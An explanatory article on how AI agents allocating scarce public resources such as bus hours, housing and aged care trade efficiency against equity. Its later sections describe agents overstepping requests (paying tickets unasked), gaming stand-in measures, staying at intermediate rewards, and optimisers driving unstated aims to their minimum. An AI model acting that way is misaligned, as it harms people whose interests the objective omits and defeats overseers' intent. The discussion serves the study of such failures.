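# How AI agents allocating scarce public resources should trade off efficiency and equity

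## What does it mean to trade efficiency against equity?

Public bodies often have to divide resources that are too scarce to meet every claim, such as bus service, hospital beds, subsidised flats and places on support programmes. Deciding who gets how much is an allocation problem. Officials have long solved these problems by hand or with formulas, and they now leave part of the work to AI agents, systems that usually run on a language model, carry out a task over several steps and take actions themselves. Either way, the decision involves two aims, efficiency and equity. Efficiency is the total benefit that a fixed stock of resources yields, and equity is fairness in how that benefit is spread. Trading efficiency against equity means accepting less total benefit in return for a fairer spread.

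The economist Arthur Okun called the conflict between efficiency and equity the "Big Tradeoff". *The Big Tradeoff averted* (2025) restates his reasoning that an efficient economy raises average living standards but also produces inequality. Much of that debate concerns incentives. In *Equity versus efficiency*, Le Grand gives the example of a social security system that reduces poverty but may also weaken people's reasons to work or save. Allocating a scarce resource can produce the same conflict even if nobody changes their behaviour, because a unit of the resource often does more good in one place than in another.

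### Efficiency and four meanings of equity

Measuring efficiency requires choosing a unit. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) measures efficiency as the sum of the benefits to all parties, and the natural unit depends on the problem. It might be dollars of delay when the US Federal Aviation Administration reassigns landing slots in bad weather, or quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, discounted for poor health) when a transplant network assigns kidneys. There can also be a choice of units within one problem. The paper counts an airline's delay once by flights and once by passengers, and a full jet counts for more than a half-empty one only when the count is by passengers.

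Equity has at least four meanings in public allocation. It can mean equal shares, equal chances (as in a lottery), priority to the worst-off, or parity between groups such as districts, races or income bands.

These meanings can conflict. Suppose a council has twelve months of rent support and six households facing eviction, four in the north of the city and two in the south. Each needs six months to keep its home, and the two households in most danger both live in the north. Equal shares would give every household two months, and all six would lose their homes. Equal chances would mean a lottery for two six-month packages, giving each household a one-in-three chance, but in seven of the fifteen possible draws both packages go to the same side of the city. Priority to the worst-off sends both packages north. If parity means the same number of packages for each side, one goes north and one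 south, and each southern household then has twice the chance of each northern one.

Each meaning also has variants. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) defines parity as equal recall across groups, where recall is the fraction of people in need whom a programme reaches. For equal shares, fair-division theory has two tests. Proportionality requires that each of n people receive at least 1/n of the whole by their own valuation. Envy-freeness, which is stricter, requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle. When two people want a single indivisible item, giving it to either of them fails both tests. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the premise that no single definition of fairness can always be met.

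Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyzed in general terms how priority to the worst-off conflicts with parity between groups. They compared two rules that agencies already use. Under hierarchical prioritization, an agency ranks categories of people by need and serves each category fully before moving to the next. If the budget runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has the same chance of being served. Under weighted prioritization, each category receives a fixed percentage of the budget. Moon and Guha proved that under the hierarchical rule, the ratio between two groups' rates of service can grow without limit as the budget shrinks.

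Their formulas are easy to apply to a small case with 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Twenty are in high need, 16 from A and four from B. With 60 places, a strict ranking by need serves all 20 and half of the other 80, which reaches 66% of group A and 54% of group B. With 20 places, it reaches 32% of A and 8% of B. The ratio of A's rate to B's rises from about 1.2 to 4, although the agency treats people with the same level of need alike in both cases. If the agency instead gives half of the 20 places to people in high need and half to the rest, the ratio is about 1.6 and stays there when the budget shrinks further, but ten of the 20 people in high need go without. People who think need alone justifies a place will see nothing unfair in the strict ranking, but people who care about parity between the groups will.

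### The alpha-fair family

A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's benefits into one score, so that a planner can rank allocations. One much-used family, alpha-fairness, has a single adjustable number. If $u_i$ is the benefit to party $i$, the planner picks the feasible allocation with the highest value of

$$W_\alpha(u)=\sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{for }\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1,\qquad W_1(u)=\sum_i \ln u_i .$$

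The number α measures the planner's aversion to inequality. Bertsimas and colleagues trace the family to Atkinson, who in 1970 adapted formulas for an individual's dislike of risk to describe a society's dislike of inequality. At α = 0, the score is the total benefit, regardless of how it is distributed. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of everyone's benefits. Maximising this sum also maximises the product of those benefits, which is the solution John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargaining between two people. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off party counts, a criterion close to the principle of justice that the philosopher John Rawls defended.

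Between these points, α works as an exchange rate. Chen and Hooker (2020) explain in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that if party $j$ has more than party $i$, a gain of one unit for $i$ makes up for a loss of $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ units for $j$. If one district makes four times as many trips as another, an extra trip in the worse-served district is worth one trip in the other at α = 0, two at α = 0.5, four at α = 1 and sixteen at α = 2.

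Some authors write the same family as a generalized mean,

$$M_p(u)=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p = 1-\alpha .$$

The scores differ from those of $W_\alpha$, but both formulas rank allocations in the same order. When p is 1, the mean is the ordinary average. In the limit as p approaches 0, it is the geometric mean, which ranks allocations the same way as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the smallest benefit. Network engineers use this family of formulas to share out bandwidth, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it as a training objective for groups of AI agents that learn together.

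### An example: 100 bus-hours and two districts

Suppose a transit agency has 100 bus service-hours for two districts of equal population. An hour of service yields 40 trips in the dense district and 10 in the outlying one, however many hours the district already has. If the dense district gets $x$ hours, its residents make $40x$ trips and residents of the outlying district make $10(100-x)$. For any α other than 1, the agency maximises

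$$\frac{(40x)^{1-\alpha}+\big(10(100-x)\big)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

At the best split, moving a few minutes of service either way cannot raise the score, so the derivative with respect to $x$ is zero:

$$40\,(40x)^{-\alpha}=10\,\big(10(100-x)\big)^{-\alpha}.$$

Collecting the terms in $x$ on one side and taking the power 1/α gives

$$\frac{40x}{10(100-x)}=4^{1/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x}{100-x}=4^{\frac{1}{\alpha}-1}.$$

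The logarithmic version leads to the same condition at α = 1, where the exponent is zero and the districts get equal hours. At α = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the dense district gets four hours for every one in the outlying district. At α = 2 the exponent is −½, and the dense district gets one hour for every two in the outlying district. As α grows without limit, the exponent approaches −1, the ratio of hours approaches one to four, and the numbers of trips approach equality. At α = 0 the condition has no solution, because an hour always adds 40 trips in the dense district and 10 in the outlying one, so the dense district gets all the hours.

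| α | Hours, dense | Hours, outlying | Trips, dense | Trips, outlying | Total trips | Gini coefficient | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 3,200 | 200 | 3,400 | 0.44 | 15% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 0.30 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1,333 | 667 | 2,000 | 0.17 | 50% |
| ∞ | 20 | 80 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 60% |

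Two rows of the table could be called "equal shares". At α = 1 the districts get the same number of hours, and in the last row they get the same number of trips. An instruction to "treat both districts equally" could mean either, and the two allocations differ by 900 trips.

The Gini coefficient is the most popular measure of inequality. It adds up the differences between all pairs of parties and divides by the number of parties times the total:

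$$G(u)=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|u_i-u_j|}{n\sum_i u_i}.$$

Zero means perfect equality. The maximum is $(n-1)/n$, which is close to 1 in a large population but only 0.5 with two districts, so the first row of the table shows the most unequal allocation possible in this example.

The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that a planner gives up by choosing a fairer allocation:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{highest total}-\text{total under the fair rule}}{\text{highest total}}.$$

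Equal hours, for instance, have a price of fairness of (4,000 − 2,500) / 4,000, or 37.5%. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the measure in 2011, along with upper limits on it. For two parties who would do equally well if each were given everything, the price of fairness at α = 1 never exceeds 8.6%. The bus agency's figure is far higher because the dense district could have at most 4,000 trips and the outlying one at most 1,000. Bertsimas and colleagues extended the limit to such unequal cases in 2012, and their formula gives a ceiling of exactly 37.5% for a ratio of four to one, so the example is a worst case for two parties of this kind.

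The trade-off can be much milder in real problems. The same researchers rescheduled about 4,000 flights by four airlines on days of bad weather. The schedule with the least total delay cut delay by roughly 10% compared with the existing rule, but some airlines gained nothing. Schedules that spread the gains more evenly gave up relatively little of that reduction.

The Pareto frontier is the set of allocations in which no aim can improve without another getting worse. If the aims are more trips for each of the two districts, every split that uses all 100 hours is on the frontier, and any plan that leaves a bus idle is below it. Alpha-fair solutions always lie on the frontier, and raising α moves the solution along part of it, from the highest total to the best outcome for the worst-off, as *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) explains for energy sharing.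 In the bus example, that part runs from 100 hours for the dense district down to 20. Below 20 hours, the dense district would be the worse-served one and the total would be lower still, so no value of α selects those splits.

### Why the numbers cannot choose α

Every split that gives the dense district between 20 and 100 hours is best for some value of α. The table lists the trips each one gives up, and better trip counts would make those figures more accurate, but whether 500 trips for people in the outlying district are worth 2,000 trips for people in the dense one is a question about values. Conversable Economist's *Equity vs Efficiency and What Other Tradeoffs* (2022) argues that economics as a whole has little to offer on which values to use, though whoever chooses should state the tradeoff openly.

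Chen and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula, so an official choosing between 0.8 and 1.7 has nothing to compare them with. A planner can instead decide which losses are acceptable and derive α from that. Bertsimas and colleagues do this for a problem with four parties, using the same curves for each choice. A manager who wants to be as fair as possible without risking more than a 20% loss in the total should choose an α of about 1. One who wants to be as efficient as possible, but will let the worst-off party fall at most 20% below the best it could have, should choose about 3. One who wants the two percentage losses to be equal should choose 2.

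Chen and Hooker prefer another parameter, Δ, which is measured in the same unit as the benefit. They build on a rule by Hooker and Williams that gives priority to everyone whose benefit is within Δ of the lowest. At Δ = 0 the rule maximises the total benefit, and at a large enough Δ it maximises the position of the worst-off. A transit board could probably argue more sensibly about a gap of 300 trips than about an α of 1.4, but it would still have to choose the size of the gap. Formal arguments also exist for particular values, especially α = 1, but they rest on premises that a public body may reject.

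A measure of equality does not remove the choice either. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of three people who could receive 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.45, 0.55 and 0.72. The second allocation is more equal by the Gini coefficient, but its total is lower and the worst-off person receives less. Chen and Hooker object more generally that such measures can give a transfer that evens out wealth among millionaires as much weight as one that helps the very poor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fairness means priority for those in need.

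The price of fairness also depends on the unit. Suppose the agency counts each district's trips as a percentage of the most that district could have. An hour then adds one percentage point in either district, so the total is the same for every split and the price of fairness is zero. Any α above zero leads to 50 hours each. Analysts commonly rescale benefits this way to make them comparable between parties, but whoever chooses the unit also settles much of the tradeoff.

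Some writers doubt that one fixed α can be right. At α = 2, the formula above gives the outlying district two thirds of the hours whether the agency has 100 hours or ten. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, argue that aversion to inequality may reasonably change with how well off a society is. They start with one ventilator and two patients. As an illustration, suppose one patient has a 20% chance of survival without the ventilator, the other has a 60% chance, and the ventilator multiplies either chance by 1.5. If the stronger patient gets it, the chances are 20% and 90%, or 1.1 expected survivors. If the weaker patient gets it, they are 30% and 60%, or 0.9 expected survivors, but the worst-off patient has a better chance.

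Hospitals normally tend to give priority to weaker patients, but crisis standards shift the priority towards total benefit. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, made saving the most lives the primary goal. Echenique and colleagues construct welfare functions that shift the same way as overall welfare falls. They also construct functions that do the reverse, and point to governments that moved education money towards vulnerable students during crises. So even if scarcity should affect α, people can disagree about whether α should rise or fall.

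### When both aims can improve

All of this applies on the frontier. Below it, a planner can often serve both aims better, so the first step with any claimed conflict is to find out where the current allocation lies. If the agency runs 60 hours in the dense district and 30 in the outlying one, and loses ten to bad timetabling, putting those ten hours into the outlying district adds 100 trips without removing any elsewhere. After that, each extra trip there means four fewer elsewhere. *Making the trade-off between efficiency and equity*, a text on health services, also recommends checking whether an inequity comes from a failure to pursue efficiency properly before treating it as a consequence of efficiency.

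Most members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, also seem to be below the frontier, according to Andersen and Maibom's *The big trade-off between efficiency and equity* (2020). Among the best performers, the paper found that more equity did go with less efficiency. A tradeoff can therefore exist despite the well-known finding that countries with higher incomes tend to have less inequality.

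The closest evidence to an allocation problem comes from Rodolfa and colleagues, who studied four programmes that could each reach only a fixed number of cases. These were mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, with room for 500 people at risk of going to jail; housing inspections in San Jose; support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador; and a hypothetical scheme to help school projects at risk of going without funding. In each, a model scored the candidates by risk and the programme selected those with the highest scores. Without adjustment for equity, the models produced large gaps between groups in recall, the share of those in need who were selected. In Kansas, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and in El Salvador the gap between groups of students was as high as 250%.

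The researchers then set a separate cut-off score for each group to equalize recall without changing the length of the list. They had expected a tradeoff, but precision, the share of people on the list who had the need, changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings. Correcting an American health-risk algorithm also served medical need better while narrowing a racial gap.

These results do not apply to every allocation. Precision measures how many selections are correct, not how much each person gains from a place. The adjustment probably had little effect on precision because it only swapped candidates near the cut-off, whose risk scores were similar. If an hour of bus service yields 40 trips in one district and 10 in the other, there are no such near-ties, and once the timetable has no waste left to cut, the agency has to choose between more trips overall and more equal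 service.

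## How much do AI agents already decide in public services?

Suppose the bus agency with 100 service-hours and two districts uses software to plan its service. A model could score neighbourhoods by need and leave the split to a planner. An optimiser could produce a complete timetable for the planner to accept or change. The planner could describe the problem to a chatbot and ask what would be fair. Or an AI agent could draw up the timetable, publish it and assign the drivers. Each arrangement involves a choice between more trips and more equal service, but who makes that choice varies, and an agent that carries out its own plan may end up making it alone.

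Public bodies already use scores on a large scale and are starting to use agents for single steps of administrative work. There is little public evidence of agents making final allocations, and even less in transit and housing. The clearest recent case of an automated allocation that staff cannot change is in Australian aged care, where the system uses hand-written rules.

### Scores that inform a caseworker

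A score is a number or category that a model gives to each case, such as the risk that a benefit claim is wrong. A caseworker then decides what to do. Designers partly decide who gets what when they choose what the model predicts, and so do managers when they set how many cases staff can take. In the San Jose housing inspections, for example, the city's capacity determined how far down the list inspectors could go. Caseworkers decide the rest, if they have time to look at each case and authority to disagree with the score.

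Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The department says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). A review can find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department has also used an algorithm against false claims for advance payments since 2021 and was still using it in April 2026. Yet in October 2026 the government stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). These statements are consistent if staff look at each flagged claim before anyone opens an investigation, but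 the model still influences which claimants have to go through a check.

The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run public health insurance, work on a much larger scale. About 250 AI models and 500 staff help to review four to five million claims a day, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026). That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims a day per staff member. Staff can look closely at only a small fraction of them, so it matters a lot how the models choose which ones.

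### A score that staff cannot change

Since November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to set how much government-funded home care an older person gets. An assessor visits or calls and enters details of the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and an algorithm assigns a funding class. The assessor can change the inputs but not the result (Liao, *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*). Ongoing support has eight funding levels (HelloCare, 2025). According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), a separate algorithm sets each person's priority category, so the software determines people's places in the queue as well as how much funding they get.

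The health department insists that the tool is not AI, because it follows rules set out in law. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) place hand-coded rules at one end and agents at the other, and point out that hand-coded systems move discretion from individual officials into the software. So in aged care, the people who wrote and approved the rules decide how care is distributed, and the tool, though simple, has more authority than most advanced systems.

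An official guide from May 2025 told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results, HelloCare reported. But the decision to end overrides had come earlier, in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to Senate hearing evidence covered in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

The department defends standardisation as a way to share limited funds consistently and equitably. It does make funding more consistent, since two people with the same answers get the same amount whoever visits them, but those two people can have different needs. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were.

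By then people had asked for 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, and most of the other finalised requests were withdrawn or had no legal standing. Of the decisions that reviewers either affirmed or changed, they changed 59%. That is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result.

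The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the Australian government, called the tool a "technological black box" in October 2026 but did not test whether its clinical results were right. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace the tool's decision with their own. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee made a similar demand in November. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

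### Optimisers that propose a plan

An optimiser searches for the allocation with the highest value of a stated objective, such as the alpha-fair formula. Whoever writes that objective and its constraints mainly decides how the resources are distributed. An official can still reject the plan, but if they see only one finished timetable, they may not learn how much less efficient a slightly fairer one would have been.

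The flight schedules that Bertsimas and colleagues computed are of this kind. The method would also suit bus timetabling, but it is hard to find a documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a transit agency letting an AI system decide how to divide service between districts. In a related move, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme plans to use computer-guided tools to generate a person's budget after an assessment of their support needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Whoever designs the calculation will largely determine how the scheme divides its money between people with different needs.

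### Language models consulted informally

A caseworker with a general-purpose chatbot can paste in notes on five households and ask which should go first. Nobody at the agency has chosen an objective for that decision, so the answer depends on how the caseworker words the question and on the model's default priority, the weighting it applies when its instructions give none. The caseworker remains responsible for the decision but may not notice that the answer includes a judgment about fairness that came from the model.

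How often this happens is unknown, but many officials have AI tools they could use this way. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) cites one official's estimate that the US State Department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week on average. *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US health department is planning a pilot to learn how its employees use more advanced AI. Official inventories list AI systems but not the questions staff type into them, so they don't show how often officials use AI this way. Researchers have also run experiments in which language models prioritise homeless people for housing, but these measure the models' answers rather than how often officials ask.

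### Agents that act

A person sets an AI agent's goal and limits, and the agent plans and carries out the steps. If the goal doesn't settle who gets what, the agent has to decide. For example, an agent told to "fill all appointments this week", with no instructions about who should get them, has to choose the recipients itself.

Governments are at an early stage with AI agents. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), an OECD working group of officials from several countries wrote that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The group is still working out what good practice looks like. Cressman's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026), published by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, gives more practical advice to state and local agencies. It recommends a clear purpose with measures of success, human oversight and ownership,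 steps to minimise known risks, and an audit trail. One of its examples is a public chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. The chatbot affects who manages to apply, while another part of the agency still decides who receives benefits.

Governments also use AI to process claims. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) cites a survey of American states by the non-profit Code for America, which found AI in document processing, fraud detection and eligibility workflows for benefits. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) adds unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. It is hard to tell from these lists who makes the decisions, since an eligibility workflow can include anything from reading a payslip to recommending a refusal.

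*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides better evidence, from 84 recent surges in demand for government services. Governments responded to 21 of them by introducing AI tools, and in the vast majority of these cases the tool handled one step of the process. Some countries let AI handle routine cases autonomously, but Schmitz and colleagues found no precedent for using agents more comprehensively.

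Staff shortages may change this. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the agency no longer had the resources. Rojas wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans involved. Rojas was discussing IT work, not benefit decisions, but benefit offices can also run short of staff.

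### Allocation inside administrative work

Even if an agency's staff decide who gets a service, the agency can still leave a good deal of the allocation to software that sets the order in which they see people, because staff time is scarce too. In October 2025, about 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment, for an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. In a queue that long, software that only sorts the list affects how long a frail person goes without help.

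Returning phone calls raises the same problem. Suppose a benefits office has 60 missed calls and six hours of staff time. Forty callers have a simple question that takes five minutes, and 20 have a complicated case that takes 20 minutes. An agent told to return as many calls as possible will put the short ones first. Staff will then return all 40 simple calls and eight complicated ones, or 48 in total. In random order, they would return about 36, reaching roughly 60% of each group. That is 25% fewer calls, a reduction known as the price of fairness. Putting short calls first leaves 12 of the 20 people with complicated cases waiting, and if this happens every day, some of them may never get a call. A manager could easily treat the order of the calls as a technical setting.

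Similarly, if an office releases appointment slots online at eight in the morning, they go to people who are free then and quick with the website. Releasing some of them by phone or later in the day would change who gets seen without changing the number of appointments.

Fraud checks distribute a burden instead of a benefit. An eligible person whose claim is flagged may wait longer for money or lose it. The AI Incident Database lists a 2025 report that an AI system at Kenya's public health insurer rejected legitimate hospital claims as fraudulent. Sidhu and Merluzzi argue that the US government has built too many tools to catch people and too few to help them, although eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year. They support this with examples of fraud detection and audit selection but don't count such tools, and the federal inventory's total of 3,611 AI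 uses, about twice as many as a year earlier, doesn't show whether they are right. Still, an agency that funds fraud detection before application help is choosing who benefits.

### When applicants use AI too

Applicants now use AI too, which affects how many claims an agency has to handle. Schmitz and colleagues use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains a service. Their definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots that have tools such as web search. Starting from 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, they kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. This left 84 potential cases across 11 jurisdictions, including nine in benefits and social protection and 19 in courts and legal services. For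 example, some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

The study does not show that AI caused these surges. In some of the services, demand began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 87% of the cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text cheaply, and they nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves. The cases therefore do not show agents applying for things on their own.

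The mechanism is simple, though. In a standard economic model, people apply when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, or when

$$pB>c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $B$ is the value of the award and $c$ is the cost of applying in money, time and stress. Take a court claim with a 30% chance of winning £200, which is worth £60 on average. If preparing it costs the equivalent of £80, few people will bother. If a chatbot cuts that to £10, many will.

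A government can push $c$ back up with fees, compulsory in-person appointments or limits on online access. Schmitz and colleagues found this kind of friction in 14 of their cases. It is quick to introduce and has worked in earlier surges, while redesigning a service can take years. But friction tends to remove poorer and more vulnerable applicants first, whatever the merit of their claims. With a £20 fee, the claim above is still worth making on paper, because it costs £30 for an expected £60, but someone with £10 left until payday cannot pay the fee. An in-person appointment is harder for someone who is disabled or cannot take time off work. Online obstacles may also stop deterring people with capable agents, and the most capable agents cost money.

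Doing nothing can be unfair too, because a backlog most harms people who cannot wait. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out in advance which services are exposed, clarify which responses are legal, and build digital identity checks into the most exposed services. With these checks, an agency could limit requests per person without charging fees.

That would not help if the extra claims come from people who were already entitled to the money. The DWP bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it assumes some eligible people will not claim. If AI helps more of them to claim, the government will have to spend more, pay each person less or tighten the rules on who qualifies.

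## Why do instructions leave the tradeoff unsettled?

If a public body stated exactly how much total benefit it would give up for a fairer distribution, an agent would only have to calculate the allocation. Instructions are often much less precise and leave a specification gap, a choice the agent must make that its instructions do not settle.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not determine which actions the user wants. In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets, although the user might have wanted it to reject the request or just report it. That user presumably knew what they wanted, and the agent could have asked. When an agent allocates scarce public resources, asking may not be enough, because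 the people who wrote the instruction may never have agreed on how to trade off efficiency and equity.

### Five kinds of gap

| Kind of gap | Instruction | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| An aim left out | "Plan the timetable that produces the most trips." | Whether to keep any service where few people travel |
| A vague word | "Give rent support to the neediest households." | Whether need means low income, poor health or danger of eviction |
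| A measurable stand-in for the real aim | "Shorten the housing waiting list." | Whether to house people or strike off those who miss a letter |
| Two aims with no exchange rate | "Increase ridership and improve access in underserved areas." | How many trips to give up for better access |
| A rule written for a different level of scarcity | "House applicants with a medical letter first, then draw lots." | Whether to keep this order when there are barely enough flats for the first group |

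An agent may have trouble noticing some of these gaps. The instruction to produce the most trips is clear, and an agent can follow it exactly while cutting off a whole district. A vague word is easier to spot, but people often miss it because they have their own meaning in mind. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a language model should show "no harmful bias". Both "harmful" and "bias" depend on the context, so the rule doesn't specify what the model should do in a new one.

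Stand-in measures cause trouble because an agent works on what the agency measures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use an example from economics in which teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though it doesn't reward any particular result. Similarly, an agency that can measure trips but not isolation might do better to push its agent less hard to increase trips.

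Even a small reward for an intermediate goal can keep an agent from pursuing the real one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then wait a very long time before it can earn anything more. If the objective also gives M/20 for every step the agent spends at an intermediate goal, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there forever. A job service that gives its agent a lot of credit for each job found and a little for each training referral could likewise end up with many referrals.

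### Why legislators leave gaps

Vague wording lets people who disagree pass a law. Suppose nine councillors must tell a bus agency how to allocate 100 service-hours. Three want 80 hours for the dense district, three want 50 and three want 33. No split is the first choice of a majority, but all nine can vote for "efficient and equitable service". *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes this pattern in constitutions, where people who disagree about what is right can still agree on an abstract formula such as "equality under the law".

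Survey evidence from the US Congress fits this account. Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staffers why statutes contain ambiguities. Ninety-nine percent recognised the need for consensus as a reason, 93% the complexity of the issue, 92% a lack of time and 91% a wish to leave decisions to agencies. The survey did not measure how often each reason applied, and it asked about statutes in general rather than laws that divide scarce resources. The staffers also said they feel obliged to settle major questions themselves. So a legislature might argue at length about who qualifies for housing support but leave the order of the waiting list to the agency because the order looks like a detail.

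The other main reason is that nobody can foresee every case. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2018), legislators often choose general language on purpose so that a statute will cover situations they could not predict. Checking every situation in advance quickly becomes impossible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction that has two switches, giving four possible settings. An agent's objective can match human values for three of the settings and still rank the fourth, a crash, above the other three. Each further switch doubles the number of settings to check.

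### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people. In theory, a principal, the person or body an agent acts for, could write a complete contract that set the agent's reward for every action in every situation. In practice, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves things out, such as what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

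They find that contracts have gaps for much the same reasons as the reward functions used to score outcomes for an AI system. No one writing either can think of every situation, thinking harder takes time and money, and some things that matter are too hard to observe or describe. They conclude that gaps in an AI system's objective are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them instead of treating each one as a mistake. Their argument concerned systems that learn from numerical rewards. Stanczak and colleagues extend it to language models, whose training also relies on a reward that covers only a small part of what people care about.

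It is sometimes sensible to leave a gap. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or they may expect a court to fill the gap with better information. A council that cannot predict in spring how many households will face eviction next winter has a good reason not to fix the relative importance of every aim or group yet. But this only works if someone with the authority to decide is available when the gap appears, as courts and agencies are in legal systems. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the usual methods of training AI systems to follow written rules have no comparable way to deal with ambiguity, either when people write the rules or when a model applies them.

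### What happens to an aim that the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically what an optimiser does to an aim that is missing from its objective. They describe the state of the world by L attributes and assume that the principal wants more of each. The agent's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used them fully, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The agent keeps improving its objective until it gets as close as possible to the highest feasible value.

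The bus agency fits this model if the council cares about two attributes, the total number of trips $T$ and the number of trips in the outlying district $y$. Each outlying trip uses time that would yield four trips in the dense district, so it reduces the total by three, and the feasible plans are those with

$$T+3y\le 4{,}000 .$$

Now suppose the council's instruction mentions only $T$. The agency starts with equal hours, which means 2,500 trips in total and 500 in the outlying district. Moving the time for one outlying trip to the dense district raises the total to 2,503. The same change raises the total as long as any outlying trips remain, so the agent can only settle where $y=0$ and $T=4{,}000$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this argument. If the agent's plan settles, every attribute the instruction omits ends at its minimum. The outlying district loses its trips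 because the time they use can raise the total elsewhere.

Whether the result is bad depends on how much the council values what it left out, which the theorem does not settle. Suppose the council's real aim is the alpha-fair score from the first section, with an inequality aversion of α = 0.5. As the agent moves hours to the dense district, the score rises from about 134 with equal hours to 141 at 80 hours, then falls to 126 at 100. An official who checked early would see more trips and a better outcome by the council's own standard, and might well tell the agent to continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a content recommender example with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two the objective included, the true value eventually fell below its starting point.

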